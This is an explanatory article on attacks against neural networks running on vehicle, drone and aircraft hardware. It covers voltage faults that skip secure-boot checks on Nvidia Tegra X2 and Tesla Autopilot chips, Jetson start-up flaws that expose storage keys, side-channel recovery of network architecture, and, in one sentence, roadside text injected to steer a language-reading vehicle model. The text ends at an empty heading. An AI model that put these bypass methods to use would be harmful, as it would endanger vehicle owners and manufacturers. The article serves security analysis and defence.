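# Security of on-board AI in vehicles and aircraft: model theft and tampering on edge hardware

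## What runs on board, and which attacks bypass the model's input?

Cars, drones and a few aircraft systems now run trained neural networks on their own computers instead of a remote server, which is called on-board inference. Vehicles need it because radio links fail and because a car that has to brake cannot wait for an answer from a data centre. It also puts the trained model, which may have taken its maker years of data collection and a great deal of computing time, inside a machine that someone else can take apart.

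Much research has focused on fooling these models from outside, for example with stickers on road signs. Other attacks target the computer that runs the model. An attacker may copy the stored model, recover its weights by taking measurements from the chip as it runs, change some of the weights in memory, or install an altered version. How practical these attacks are depends on ordinary engineering details, such as where the model file is stored and who holds the keys to it.

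### From a camera frame to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the work of a car's vision system into sensing, data processing, perception and output. In a forward camera, for example, the image sensor converts light into a frame, which is a grid of brightness values, and sends it over a cable to the on-board computer, which writes it to working memory. Software on the computer filters and calibrates the frame and aligns it in time with readings from other sensors. An edge accelerator (a GPU, tensor processor or similar chip that runs neural networks inside a device) then fetches the frame and the network's stored numbers from memory and does the arithmetic.

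The model outputs a short list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a label such as "pedestrian". A separate program, the planner, works out a path through the free space, and control units translate the path into throttle, steering and brake commands. At 30 camera frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 0.9 metres. Any security check on the running model has to share those 33 milliseconds with the model itself.

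Most vehicles combine several sensors. Some designs merge data from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) early, inside a shared network. Others process each sensor's data separately and compare the results at the end. Gupta and Passerone point out that separate results are easier to cross-check, whereas a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread once the data is merged.

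On-board hardware varies widely. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras, no lidar and one central computer for Tesla's HW4 generation. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a custom chip, and Baidu's can perform up to 1,200 trillion operations per second. Small drones carry far less. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two boards of roughly the class that fits in a drone: Nvidia's Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 general arithmetic cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has 1,024, plus 32 cores for matrix multiplication.

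The best-documented aircraft example is PilotEye, a camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilot. The avionics firm Avidyne supplies the hardware, and the Swiss company Daedalean supplies the neural network. According to Aerospace Testing International, the system can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and a small drone at a few hundred yards.

### How far neural networks have got in certified aircraft

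Certification of machine learning in aircraft has not got very far, although the industry has been close for years. Aviation grades each function by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Daedalean applied for certification of its traffic detection at level C in December 2021 and at first planned to have it in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June 2025, two of four audits were complete and the expected date had moved to the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). Destinus (2026), a defence manufacturer, announced in January that it had bought Daedalean. Its press release describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but does not name a certificate.

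The other notable case is a compact network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude. It is a level D function and leaves every decision with the pilot. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on the evidence that would show the network complies with the rules. (Cofer works for Collins.) The agreement is real progress, but it does not show that the function is flying in service.

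The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, has not yet responded to public comments on them. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* examined whether GPUs could comply with the agency's guidance on avionics hardware and identified challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI already supports commercial aviation but still faces certification hurdles in safety-critical roles. Military aircraft are not held up by civil certification, so the aircraft most exposed to capture may also adopt neural networks fastest.

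### Layers, weights and one sum in numbers

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. The stored numbers, called weights, are set during training and determine what the network computes. Here, "weights" also includes biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The network's architecture is the type, order, size and settings of its layers.

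Suppose one sum takes in three brightness values, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The weights are 0.803, −0.498 and 0.304, and the bias is 0.100. The result is

0.5 × 0.803 + 0.2 × (−0.498) + 0.9 × 0.304 + 0.100 = 0.6755.

A common next step is to replace negative results with zero and keep positive ones, so 0.6755 passes to the next layer. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes this sum at every position. In a dense layer, each sum covers all the inputs. A working network has thousands to many millions of weights.

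Quantisation means storing the weights in few bits, often as 8-bit integers between −128 and 127, to save memory and time. With a step size of 0.01, the three weights above become 80, −50 and 30, and the sum is 0.67, an error of under one per cent. Each weight now takes one byte instead of the four bytes of a standard 32-bit number. Horvath and colleagues ran 8-bit weights on the newer of their two boards and 16-bit weights on the older one, whose GPU does not support 8-bit arithmetic.

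The example also shows what hardware attacks can use. The chip has to compute the sum in steps. With the quantised weights, the running total goes from 0.40 to 0.30, 0.57 and finally 0.67. Each value depends on one more weight than the last, and Horvath and colleagues exploited this regularity. Memory errors matter too, since flipping the top bit of the stored 80 turns it into −48.

### The life of a model file

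A model passes through several hands and several machines before it meets a camera frame. Practice differs between makers, but the usual course is this:

1. On the training server, the weights are ordinary files. Anyone with access to the training system can read them in the clear.
2. Engineers quantise the network and compile it for a particular chip. Nvidia's TensorRT software, for instance, times several implementations of the same calculation against one another and picks the fastest. The compiled file is hard to read, but that is no lock: Horvath and colleagues reverse-engineered TensorRT's output to learn how it represents the weights.
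3. The manufacturer signs the file with a private key, and the vehicle can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the signing. It hides nothing.
4. The file travels to the vehicle over a mobile network, or through a cable in the workshop. An encrypted connection normally protects it on the way, but that protection ends at the receiving computer unless the manufacturer has also encrypted the file itself.
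5. In the vehicle's flash storage, the file is secret only if the manufacturer chose to encrypt it there. The vehicle has to be able to decrypt it without help, so the key, or the means to use it, lies in the same vehicle.
6. At start-up, a loader decrypts the file if necessary and copies it to working memory. Here the weights usually lie in the clear. Some processors encrypt their working memory as well, which confines the readable copy to the inside of the chip, but the accelerator still has to multiply by plain numbers.

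Model encryption tends to be strongest in transit, where the manufacturer controls both ends, and to end inside the machine, which the attacker may own. In aviation, the model file also stays the same for a long time. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's initial approvals will cover only models that no longer change once deployed, and that changing the inference hardware requires the applicant to reassess which assurance objectives need new work.

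### What counts as bypassing the input

A prompt-independent attack reaches the model through its hardware, memory, files or software rather than through its inputs. The word "prompt" comes from chatbots, where it means the text a user types, and the equivalent input in a car is the camera frame.

Attacks through the model's input are better known. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. Other groups have used printed patches to hide pedestrians from detectors, or lasers to add false points to a lidar scan. If a vehicle's model can read language, an attacker can also inject text by writing an instruction on a roadside board and hoping the model follows it. In all these cases, the computer works as designed and the model's weights are intact, but the output is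 wrong because of what reached the sensors.

Some attacks are borderline. Splicing into the camera cable to feed in false frames involves opening up the vehicle, but the attack still acts through the model's input, and Gupta and Passerone classify it that way. Querying a model many times and training an imitation on its answers also works through the input. The attack by Horvath and colleagues needs inputs that the attacker knows, and for 8-bit weights, inputs that the attacker chooses. It still counts as prompt-independent because the weights leak through the chip's electromagnetic emissions, not through the model's answers.

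Separating attacks on the model's input from attacks that bypass it is useful because defences against one rarely work against the other. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) gives an example of each involving heat. An attacker can warm objects in front of a thermal camera to create false pedestrians, and a program inside the car can read the chip's temperature to learn which network is running. Neither hardening the camera nor hiding the temperature readings stops both attacks.

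### The mechanisms in brief

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which the computer checks each program's signature before running it. The checks begin with code fixed in the chip, so an altered program should fail to start.

A hardware key is a secret key that the manufacturer permanently stores in a chip. Decryption and identity checks depend on it. In a sound design, software can use the key through the chip but cannot read it.

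A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals information about the computation. An attacker typically collects many traces, each a recording of one run, and uses correlation analysis to find a secret value by checking which guess best predicts the traces.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a computing error, for example by briefly disturbing the supply voltage, in the hope that the chip skips a check or produces a wrong result that helps the attacker. It does not always require modifying the hardware. Aaryan and Zhou cite two attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that exploit a processor's own voltage and frequency control.

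A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor where hardware isolates code and data from the main operating system. It can protect a model from a compromised operating system, but not necessarily from someone holding a probe over the chip.

A bit-flip attack changes a network's behaviour by flipping selected bits of its stored parameters. One way to do this is Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Error-correcting memory (ECC) uses extra bits to correct small errors and detect some larger ones.

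### Who attacks, and what for

An attacker may want to copy the model, alter it or stop it. These goals threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively, the three properties that security engineers try to protect. What attackers can achieve depends mostly on how much access they have.

An owner or a thief has the device and as much time as they like to attack it. Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who can open the case and place probes but finds no programming errors to exploit. Researchers who attacked Tesla's Autopilot computer were in the same position. Defending against owners is awkward for a carmaker because they have every right to access the device.

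A co-resident program runs without special privileges on the same chip as the driving software. Aaryan and Zhou give the infotainment system and the update client as examples. Even where designers have isolated memory, embedded Linux systems often let any program read temperature and clock speed, because thermal protection depends on those readings. The evidence for cars is limited. Aaryan and Zhou took their own measurements on an Intel workstation, and they rate most of the published software attacks as relevant to vehicles only by analogy.

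A remote intruder has to turn a network connection into privileges on the right computer. This is hard, but the same route may then work on many vehicles at once. A supplier already has access to development files, and a mechanic to diagnostic tools, and both have a plausible reason to use them.

An opponent who captures a craft is in a similar position to the thief, but has a better laboratory and possibly a damaged machine. Destinus says it will use Daedalean's technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones. Some weapons of that kind will fail and land more or less intact on the enemy's side of the front line.

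| Attacker | Access | Asset within reach | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or thief with the device | Full physical access, no time limit | Stored model file, keys, weights in use | Copy the model for a rival product; alter it to remove limits on one's own vehicle |
| Co-resident program | Ordinary process on the shared chip | Temperature, power and clock readings; shared computing capacity | Identify the network or parts of its architecture; perhaps slow it down |
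| Remote intruder | Network link, then privileges gained by a break-in | Update system, stored files, running software | Alter or stop the model in many vehicles; copy it from a distance |
| Supplier or mechanic | Legitimate access during development or repair | Model before signing; on-board computer in the workshop | Install an altered model that passes the usual checks; copy the files |
| Opponent who captures the craft | Full physical access to a craft that may be damaged | Everything stored on board | Copy the model and learn how to evade or deceive the remaining fleet |

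Achieving one of these goals can also help an attacker achieve another. Horvath and colleagues give two reasons to steal weights: they are a trade secret, and they help in designing an attack through the model's input. An attack computed with full knowledge of the target's weights is called a white-box attack. An attacker who has recovered only some of the weights can build a surrogate model, a network built or trained to behave like the original, and prepare the attack on that. A thief can therefore take one car apart in private, then use a sticker to attack other cars that run the same model file.

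## Can someone who holds the device copy the stored model?

Someone who holds the device can sometimes copy the model. If the manufacturer left the model file unencrypted, anyone who can read the device's flash storage can copy it. If the manufacturer encrypted it, an attacker has to obtain the key or get the device to use it. Researchers have done one or the other on chips used in Teslas and on modules sold for drones and robots. They have mostly published program code, user data and keys. None of the attacks described here led to the publication of a driving model's weights, although one came close.

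### Unencrypted model files

The best-known count of unprotected models comes from phone apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed 46,753 popular Android apps and found that 41 per cent of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the file. The researchers also extracted models from 66 per cent of the apps that did use some protection, with simple techniques that observe an app while it runs. These figures are five years old, and a phone app is much easier to get hold of than a car's computer. No comparable count appears to exist for vehicles.

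In *Glitching AP4*, a conference talk on Tesla's Autopilot computer, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues list the flash storage of the older, Nvidia-based generations from 2016 and 2017 as unencrypted. Tesla moved to encrypted storage when it introduced its own chips in 2019. An attacker with one of the older boards could have copied the model files straight from its storage, without any of the attacks below, unless Tesla had encrypted those files separately.

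### Why encryption depends on secure boot

A vehicle has to decrypt its own files without outside help, so it carries the key. If that key depends on a hardware key inside the main chip, a thief who removes the flash memory and connects it to another computer gets only encrypted data.

The chip must still restrict which programs can use the key, and it does this through secure boot, a check at start-up. The manufacturer writes the approved programs so that they don't expose decrypted files. But if an attacker's own program passes the check, the attacker can have the chip decrypt the model and save a copy without ever learning the key. Strong encryption is therefore of little use on a device with a weak start-up check.

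The accelerator needs decrypted weights to run the model, but the designer can choose where in memory to decrypt them. If they are in ordinary working memory, any program with full privileges can read them. A more careful design decrypts them only in memory that the main operating system cannot reach, so an attacker who controls that system still cannot copy the model.

### How a voltage fault gets past a signature check

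A processor works correctly only within a range of supply voltages. If the voltage drops briefly, the processor may store a wrong value, misread an instruction or skip one. It usually crashes, but occasionally the error occurs where an attacker wants it.

In outline, a start-up program that checks signatures does four things:

1. Load the next program from flash storage.
2. Check whether its signature is valid.
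3. If it is not valid, jump to an error routine and stop.
4. Run the program.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the next program with an altered one. Step 2 correctly finds that the signature is invalid. If a voltage fault then makes the processor skip the jump in step 3, it continues to step 4 and runs the altered program, without the attacker having forged a signature or broken any cryptography. In Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, Christian Werling, one of the TU Berlin researchers, described the effect on a processor: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

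Most attempts fail, but the attacker can restart the chip and try again. The important measure is the average time to a success, which is 1 ÷ (success rate × attempts per second). Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, point out that a fault that works 1 per cent of the time can be better than one that works 10 per cent of the time, if the attacker can try it much more often. For example, the 1 per cent fault succeeds every half a second on average at 200 attempts a second, while the 10 per cent fault takes more than three seconds at three attempts a second.

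Smartcard makers began hardening their chips against such faults around 2000, and hackers later used faults to break the security of the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. Bittner and colleagues also cite work from 2018 in which researchers used voltage faults to extract software from car control units. They complain that makers of much larger chips seem to have forgotten the need for protection against these attacks.

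### The Nvidia Tegra X2

The Tegra X2, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2016, combines general-purpose cores with a GPU. It was used in Tesla's Autopilot hardware and the infotainment systems of some Mercedes and Hyundai cars. Bittner and colleagues, most of them at TU Berlin, wanted to know whether it shared a weakness of its predecessor, the Tegra X1, which hackers had attacked with voltage faults to get into the Nintendo Switch games console.

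The researchers attacked a Jetson TX2, a development board that carries the same chip, rather than a car. They had full physical access to the board and could modify it, restart it as often as they liked and load some test software of their own. They also had leaked source code for the Tegra X1's start-up software, which they say greatly improved their understanding of the X2. An attacker with a locked production unit would have a harder time at the beginning, although much of what the team learned about the chip would still apply.

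When the X2 starts, a small dedicated processor first runs code that Nvidia permanently built into the chip. This code loads a second program from flash, decrypts it and checks its signature. The second program prepares the system for software from the carmaker or other manufacturer. These manufacturers can also sign and encrypt their own software, but they have to switch the feature on.

The researchers found that a hidden loader in the fixed code was an easier target than the signature check. Nvidia uses this loader for testing. It accepts a program over a serial cable and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking for a signature. On chips that Nvidia has shipped, permanent settings called fuses turn the loader off. During each start-up, the fixed code checks those fuses to determine whether to open the loader. The researchers opened it by causing a voltage fault during that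 check.

The team's first successes came after roughly eight hours of automated searching. Once they knew what worked, they could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They then copied the protected start-up code and the keys the chip uses to decrypt Nvidia's second program, and decrypted that program. They write that an attacker could use the same method to decrypt a manufacturer's own start-up software on a particular product. They extracted no user data and reported no model files, which is unsurprising because they tested a development board that had never been used to drive a car.

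Bittner and colleagues call the equipment cheap and readily available but give no total price. The attack's speed matters more than the equipment's price. Because the attack takes only seconds, a small circuit hidden in the device could repeat it at every start, letting someone run altered software permanently. The same weakness therefore threatens a model's integrity as well as its secrecy.

Nvidia reproduced the result and says all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For devices already in use, it suggested physical obstacles, such as covering the board with tough epoxy resin or fixing metal shields over sensitive parts. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker who only wants to break into one device could move the chip to a custom-made board. They also say firmware patches cannot easily prevent the attack. The X2 accepts only small corrections to its fixed code, and these have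 to go into its fuses.

In December 2025, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) described a flaw in the fixed code of every Tegra X2. Katze started with an augmented-reality headset whose maker had shut down its activation servers. After finding weaknesses in the headset's software, she used fault injection on a development board to copy the chip's fixed code. Reading that code, she found the flaw in the USB recovery mode and exploited it to run her own code with the highest privileges.

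According to Katze, the exploit also works on versions 2 and 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot hardware. Red Hot Cyber reports that an attacker must have physical access to the device and carry out a complex series of steps. Still, connecting over USB is much easier than causing a precisely timed voltage fault. The hard laboratory work had to be done only once, because its result applies to every chip of the same type.

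Nvidia cannot repair this flaw with a software update. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the same problem in the Tegra X1, the chip used in the Switch console. A flaw in the chip's unchangeable code remained in every console already sold, and only newly manufactured consoles could be free of it. Cars last longer than consoles, so those with an X2 may keep the flaw for many years.

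### Tesla's own Autopilot computer

In 2019 Tesla replaced the Nvidia processors with a chip of its own design. Press accounts of the attack on this chip are confusing, partly because the TU Berlin group attacked two different Tesla computers in 2023. That summer the group presented a voltage attack on the AMD-based infotainment computer, which runs the screen. In December it presented the attack on Autopilot, the computer that runs the driving networks. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that all Tesla models are said to be vulnerable, which goes further than the researchers' published description of the talk.

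Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) identifies the December target as the third hardware generation, HW3. The later talk by Kühnapfel and colleagues covers the fourth, HW4. Separate pieces of work therefore cover every generation since 2016, but none covers the first, which dates from 2014 and used a Mobileye processor.

| Generation | Main processor | Flash storage | Published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
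| HW2 (2016) and HW2.5 (2017) | Nvidia Tegra X2 | Unencrypted | Katze, through USB recovery mode; Bittner and colleagues attacked the same chip on a development board |
| HW3 (2019) | Two Tesla chips | Encrypted | TU Berlin talk of December 2023, with a voltage fault |
| HW4 (2023) | Two Tesla chips, second generation | Encrypted | Kühnapfel and colleagues, with a voltage fault |

#### The attack on HW3

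The researchers used a circuit board from a scrapped vehicle, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. As with the X2, they needed to have the board on a bench and be free to modify it. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of their tools at about €600, which excludes labour. Keysight reports that the team spent several months adapting its circuit to the board and many hours finding a fault that worked.

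On HW3, a security processor checks the signature of every program that the main chip loads. The driving software runs on a hardened version of Linux that blocks unauthorized logins, so the researchers tried to start a recovery version that allows remote login. They caused a voltage fault during the security processor's check, which made the recovery version load and gave them full administrator rights.

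According to the talk's published abstract, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the attack let the team extract arbitrary code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including a device-specific key that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO reports that the user data included video, with GPS coordinates, that a previous owner of the car had deleted. Keysight notes that encryption prevented access to some of the data. The abstract mentions that Autopilot's security protects Tesla's machine-learning models from competitors, but it does not claim that the researchers extracted any.

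Keysight calls the TU Berlin team's attack the most basic form of fault injection and says that any professional hardware security laboratory could reproduce it with modern commercial equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, so it has an interest in saying this. But the team succeeded with cheap tools, and Keysight's surprise that the chip had no protection against faults seems fair.

#### The attack on HW4, and how Tesla protects the weights

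Kühnapfel and colleagues found that the attack worked mostly the same way on HW4. They met no new protection but had to remove more parts from the board. In about half an hour of measurements on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. At roughly 33 attempts a second, that is one success every six seconds.

This attack targets the root certificate in Tesla's signature system. The root certificate is used to verify an issuing authority, which certifies the key that signs each program. The chip permanently stores a short fingerprint of the genuine root certificate and, at start-up, compares the certificate in flash with that fingerprint. The researchers replaced the certificate in flash with their own and used a fault to bypass the comparison. The later checks worked correctly, but they accepted the researchers' software because the researchers had signed it themselves.

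Administrator rights still do not give direct access to the weights. HW4 protects them separately from the rest of the storage:

1. The car downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla and asks for the key to them.
2. Tesla's server encrypts this weight key for the particular Autopilot computer, signs the message and sends it.
3. A safety processor in the car decrypts the weight key. It then encrypts the key again, using another key that belongs to the chip, and the computer saves the result in flash.
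4. When the networks have to run, the chip recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights in secure memory that belongs to the neural-network accelerator. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

This design is much better than keeping plain files on unencrypted storage. An intruder who reads the flash finds only encrypted weights, and one who controls Linux cannot read the accelerator's secure memory. The weak point is step 3, where the safety processor temporarily holds the decrypted weight key in its ordinary memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract. They also list the key that protects the flash storage, but with a question mark, and say that the chip's most basic keys seem to be safe.

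Anyone who has both the encrypted weights and the weight key should be able to decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, outside the protection of Tesla's secure memory. The researchers warn that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but their slides do not present any recovered weights. To get a working model, a thief would also need the architecture and an understanding of Tesla's file formats. Of these attacks, the one on HW4 has come closest to copying a driving model. It is reasonable to treat the weights as exposed, although the last step to a copied model is still undocumented.

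#### What Tesla can repair

The researchers had told Tesla about the HW3 attack by the time of their talk, according to Aussiedlerbote. Tesla appears not to have replied publicly. HW4 came out in 2023, the same year as the talk, and designing a chip takes much longer than that, so HW4's lack of new protection does not show that Tesla ignored the warning.

An update probably cannot remove the basic weakness, because the code that checks against the stored fingerprint is fixed in the chip, and the chip's reaction to a voltage drop depends on its physical design. But Tesla may be able to limit the damage. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware slots, where a program can use a key without having it in memory. An update could make step 3 considerably safer if Tesla's software can handle the weight key this way on the existing chip, but it is unclear from the slides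 whether it can.

There is also a case for giving outsiders some access. The abstract of the 2023 talk argues that the security that protects Tesla's models also keeps camera recordings and sensor data from third parties who could use them to investigate crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that independent analysis can uncover privacy violations and security flaws, and they expect the opportunity for such analysis to disappear. A carmaker could give crash investigators the recordings without the weights, since these are different files with different keys. It would be harder to accommodate researchers who want to examine the model itself.

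### Start-up flaws in Nvidia's Jetson modules

Few makers of drones or robots design their own chips, and many build their products around Nvidia's Jetson modules. Since early 2025, Nvidia and outside researchers have disclosed several flaws in the way these modules start. Most are errors in software that can be updated, unlike the weaknesses of the Tegra X2, and an attacker can exploit them without a voltage fault.

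*Security Advisory* (Kaiser, September 2026) explains how a Jetson protects its storage. The main part of the storage stays encrypted while the power is off. During start-up, a script gets the passphrase from a small program in the module's TEE and uses it to unlock the storage. Even the technician who set up the module never sees this passphrase. Once the storage is unlocked, the program should stop giving out the passphrase.

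Kaiser, a researcher at the security company ONEKEY, found that the start-up script trusted a settings file that someone with physical access could change. By altering the file, he gained administrator rights while the TEE was still answering requests, and he obtained the passphrase. Secure boot did not prevent this because it checks who approved a program, not whether the program contains mistakes, and the flawed script was Nvidia's own and had a valid signature.

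With the passphrase, an attacker can read everything on the encrypted storage. That would include a model, unless its maker had encrypted the model file a second time, as Tesla does. Kaiser demonstrated the attack on a running device whose storage was already encrypted, but he was testing Nvidia's platform and was not trying to steal a model.

The earlier flaws differ in how much they matter for copying the model. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025) describes a flaw in the recovery mode of Jetson AGX Orin modules and the related IGX Orin computers that lets someone with physical access load untrusted code. When Nvidia released the fix, it was not known in detail how an attack would work or whether one had occurred, according to heise online's *AI platforms*. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX* suggests that the smaller Orin NX could also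 be affected, but the writer was guessing and promised to ask colleagues.

The next flaw mainly allows tampering. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-33182* (2025) describes how a user with high privileges could corrupt the Device Tree, the description of the hardware that Linux reads when it starts. The official severity score includes no loss of confidentiality. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists the affected and fixed versions.

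Three more flaws followed on 31 March 2026. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson Linux initrd nvluks TApp Not Disabled Info Disclosure* (2026) describes one in which Nvidia's software failed to disable a program in the TEE after start-up. Kaiser later reached the same program. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* describes another, which let someone with physical access interfere with the commands that the module receives as it starts. The affected products range from the small Orin Nano to the new Thor modules.

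The third March flaw is unusual because it does not require possession of the device. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* describes an insecure default setting that might expose encrypted data on devices that share the same machine ID, a number meant to be unique to each computer. The official score is based on an attacker who can work over a network and needs no privileges. If a drone maker copied one storage image onto a whole production run, many drones might have the same ID. Capturing one drone could then help an attacker get at encrypted data on the others, although there is no public example of this.

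| Flaw | Published | Access needed | What an attacker might achieve | Jetson Linux versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148 | February 2025 | Physical | Load untrusted code | 36.4.3 |
| CVE-2025-33182 | October 2025 | High privileges | Corrupt the hardware description | 35.6.3 |
| CVE-2026-24148 | March 2026 | Network | Expose encrypted data on devices with the same ID | 35.6.4, 36.5 |
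| CVE-2026-24153 | March 2026 | Physical, low privileges | Obtain secrets from the storage-encryption program | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 |
| CVE-2026-24154 | March 2026 | Physical | Run code and read data | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 |
| Kaiser's flaw | September 2026 | Physical | Obtain the storage passphrase | 35.6.5, 36.5.2, 39.2.1 |

Some of these repairs were short-lived. The UAE Cyber Security Council advised users to install 35.6.4, 36.5 or 38.4 to fix the March flaws. The flaw Kaiser found on 13 May, six weeks after the March disclosure, affected those same versions. Nvidia reproduced it by June and had released most of the fixes when Kaiser published on 3 September, but the 38.x versions, which run on two of the Thor modules, still had no fix.

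Manufacturers with connected products can do this through routine software updates. Updates help much less once someone has taken the device, because a thief will not install them and a crashed drone keeps the software it had when it crashed. Kaiser suggests settings that make his attack harder, such as restricting access to the start-up menu and replacing Nvidia's default key with one's own, but these must also be in place before the device is lost.

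### Captured drones

Ukraine says it has found Jetson Orin modules in four Russian weapons: the V2U and Molniya attack drones, the Shahed MS001 (a version of an Iranian-designed long-range drone), and the air-launched S-71. Orin modules are powerful enough to run a neural network that finds objects in camera images. One of the boards that Horvath and colleagues attacked belongs to the same family.

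The hardware is the easiest part of these reports for an outsider to check, because investigators can photograph a module and read its markings. Claims about what the weapon does with the module need more evidence. A Jetson can run a network that chooses targets, but it can also compare the ground below with a stored map, follow a target that a human has picked, or just process video. Investigators may infer autonomy from the combination of cameras, computer and radio equipment, or from how a drone behaved before it crashed. Such inferences can be reasonable, but they do not establish which network was running, how well it worked, or what data its makers used for training.

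The stored files could answer some of those questions. If the makers did not encrypt the storage, an investigator with an intact module could copy the model much as one copies files from a memory card. If they used Nvidia's standard encryption and one of the affected software versions, the flaws above might give the investigator access. Copying would be harder if the module were damaged or the drone erased its keys on capture. An investigator who recovered the compiled file would still have to work out its format, with as much time as conditions at the front allowed.

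There is no known public report of anyone recovering neural-network weights from any of these four weapons. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because an intelligence service that had the weights would have reason to keep that secret. It could use them to study how to hide vehicles from the network or mislead it, and announcing the find would encourage Russia to retrain the model and encrypt the next one.

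## What does a running chip reveal about the network's structure and inputs?

An attacker who cannot decrypt the model file can still measure the chip's power use, radio emissions and running time while it runs the model. These all depend on the network's architecture. Researchers have used such measurements to work out the layers of networks they knew nothing about and to reconstruct images that a chip was processing. Some attacks need no probe, because programs on the same computer can read the chip's temperature, clock speed or power use.

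### Why layers leave different patterns

A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field that a probe near the chip can pick up. The signal is strong while thousands of multipliers are busy and weaker while they wait for data. How long the signal lasts depends largely on the amount of arithmetic.

For one image, the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is

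(input channels × filter height × filter width) × (number of filters × output height × output width).

A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, to a stack of pictures, called channels, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. With 16 input channels, 32 filters of 3 × 3 and outputs of 56 × 56, it needs about 14.5 million multiplications but has only 4,608 weights (ignoring biases). A dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs about one million multiplications and has as many weights, each of which it uses once. The convolutional layer therefore tends to produce a long, busy stretch of signal, and the dense layer a short one in which the chip spends much of its time fetching weights. A pooling layer, which shrinks the picture by keeping, say, the largest value in each small square, needs no weights.

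*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that simple inspection of a power trace can show where one layer ends and the next begins. Weights are harder to recover, and an attacker usually needs the architecture first. Correlation analysis, which Horvath and colleagues used in *BarraCUDA* to test guesses at a weight, requires the attacker to know which inputs the chip multiplies by that weight and roughly when.

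Knowing the architecture also helps attackers who imitate a network by querying it instead of measuring its weights. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *DeepTheft* that this method is inefficient for a complicated network unless the attacker knows its architecture.

### Recognising a network from a list

Designing a new network is expensive, so many developers use a published design, which an attacker can simply try to recognise. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, who also wrote *BarraCUDA*, tested this on Nvidia's Jetson Nano in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024). They ran 15 well-known image networks with between 2.5 million and 43.3 million weights, and recorded the GPU's emissions without opening the chip's package.

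Some differences are visible to the naked eye. The three DenseNet networks produce similar patterns but take different amounts of time. NASNetMobile takes about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal repeatedly drops almost to zero.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to recognise the patterns. They made eight versions of each architecture with different random weights and kept three for the final test, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising the effects of particular weights. It correctly identified the architecture from a single trace in 99 per cent of 900 tests.

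Horváth and colleagues tested the attack under favourable conditions. They used the same board for training and for the attack, ran its GPU at a low, fixed clock speed and had the board signal the start of each run. The input images measured 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than a car's camera frames. A more basic limit is that the classifier has only 15 possible answers, so the attack fails if a carmaker has designed its own network, as the researchers acknowledge. They think a persistent attacker could cover many more designs by learning to recognise individual layers. On a small network with three dense layers, they showed how to find the boundaries between layers by removing one layer at a time and comparing the traces.

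### TPUXtract and designs that are not on a list

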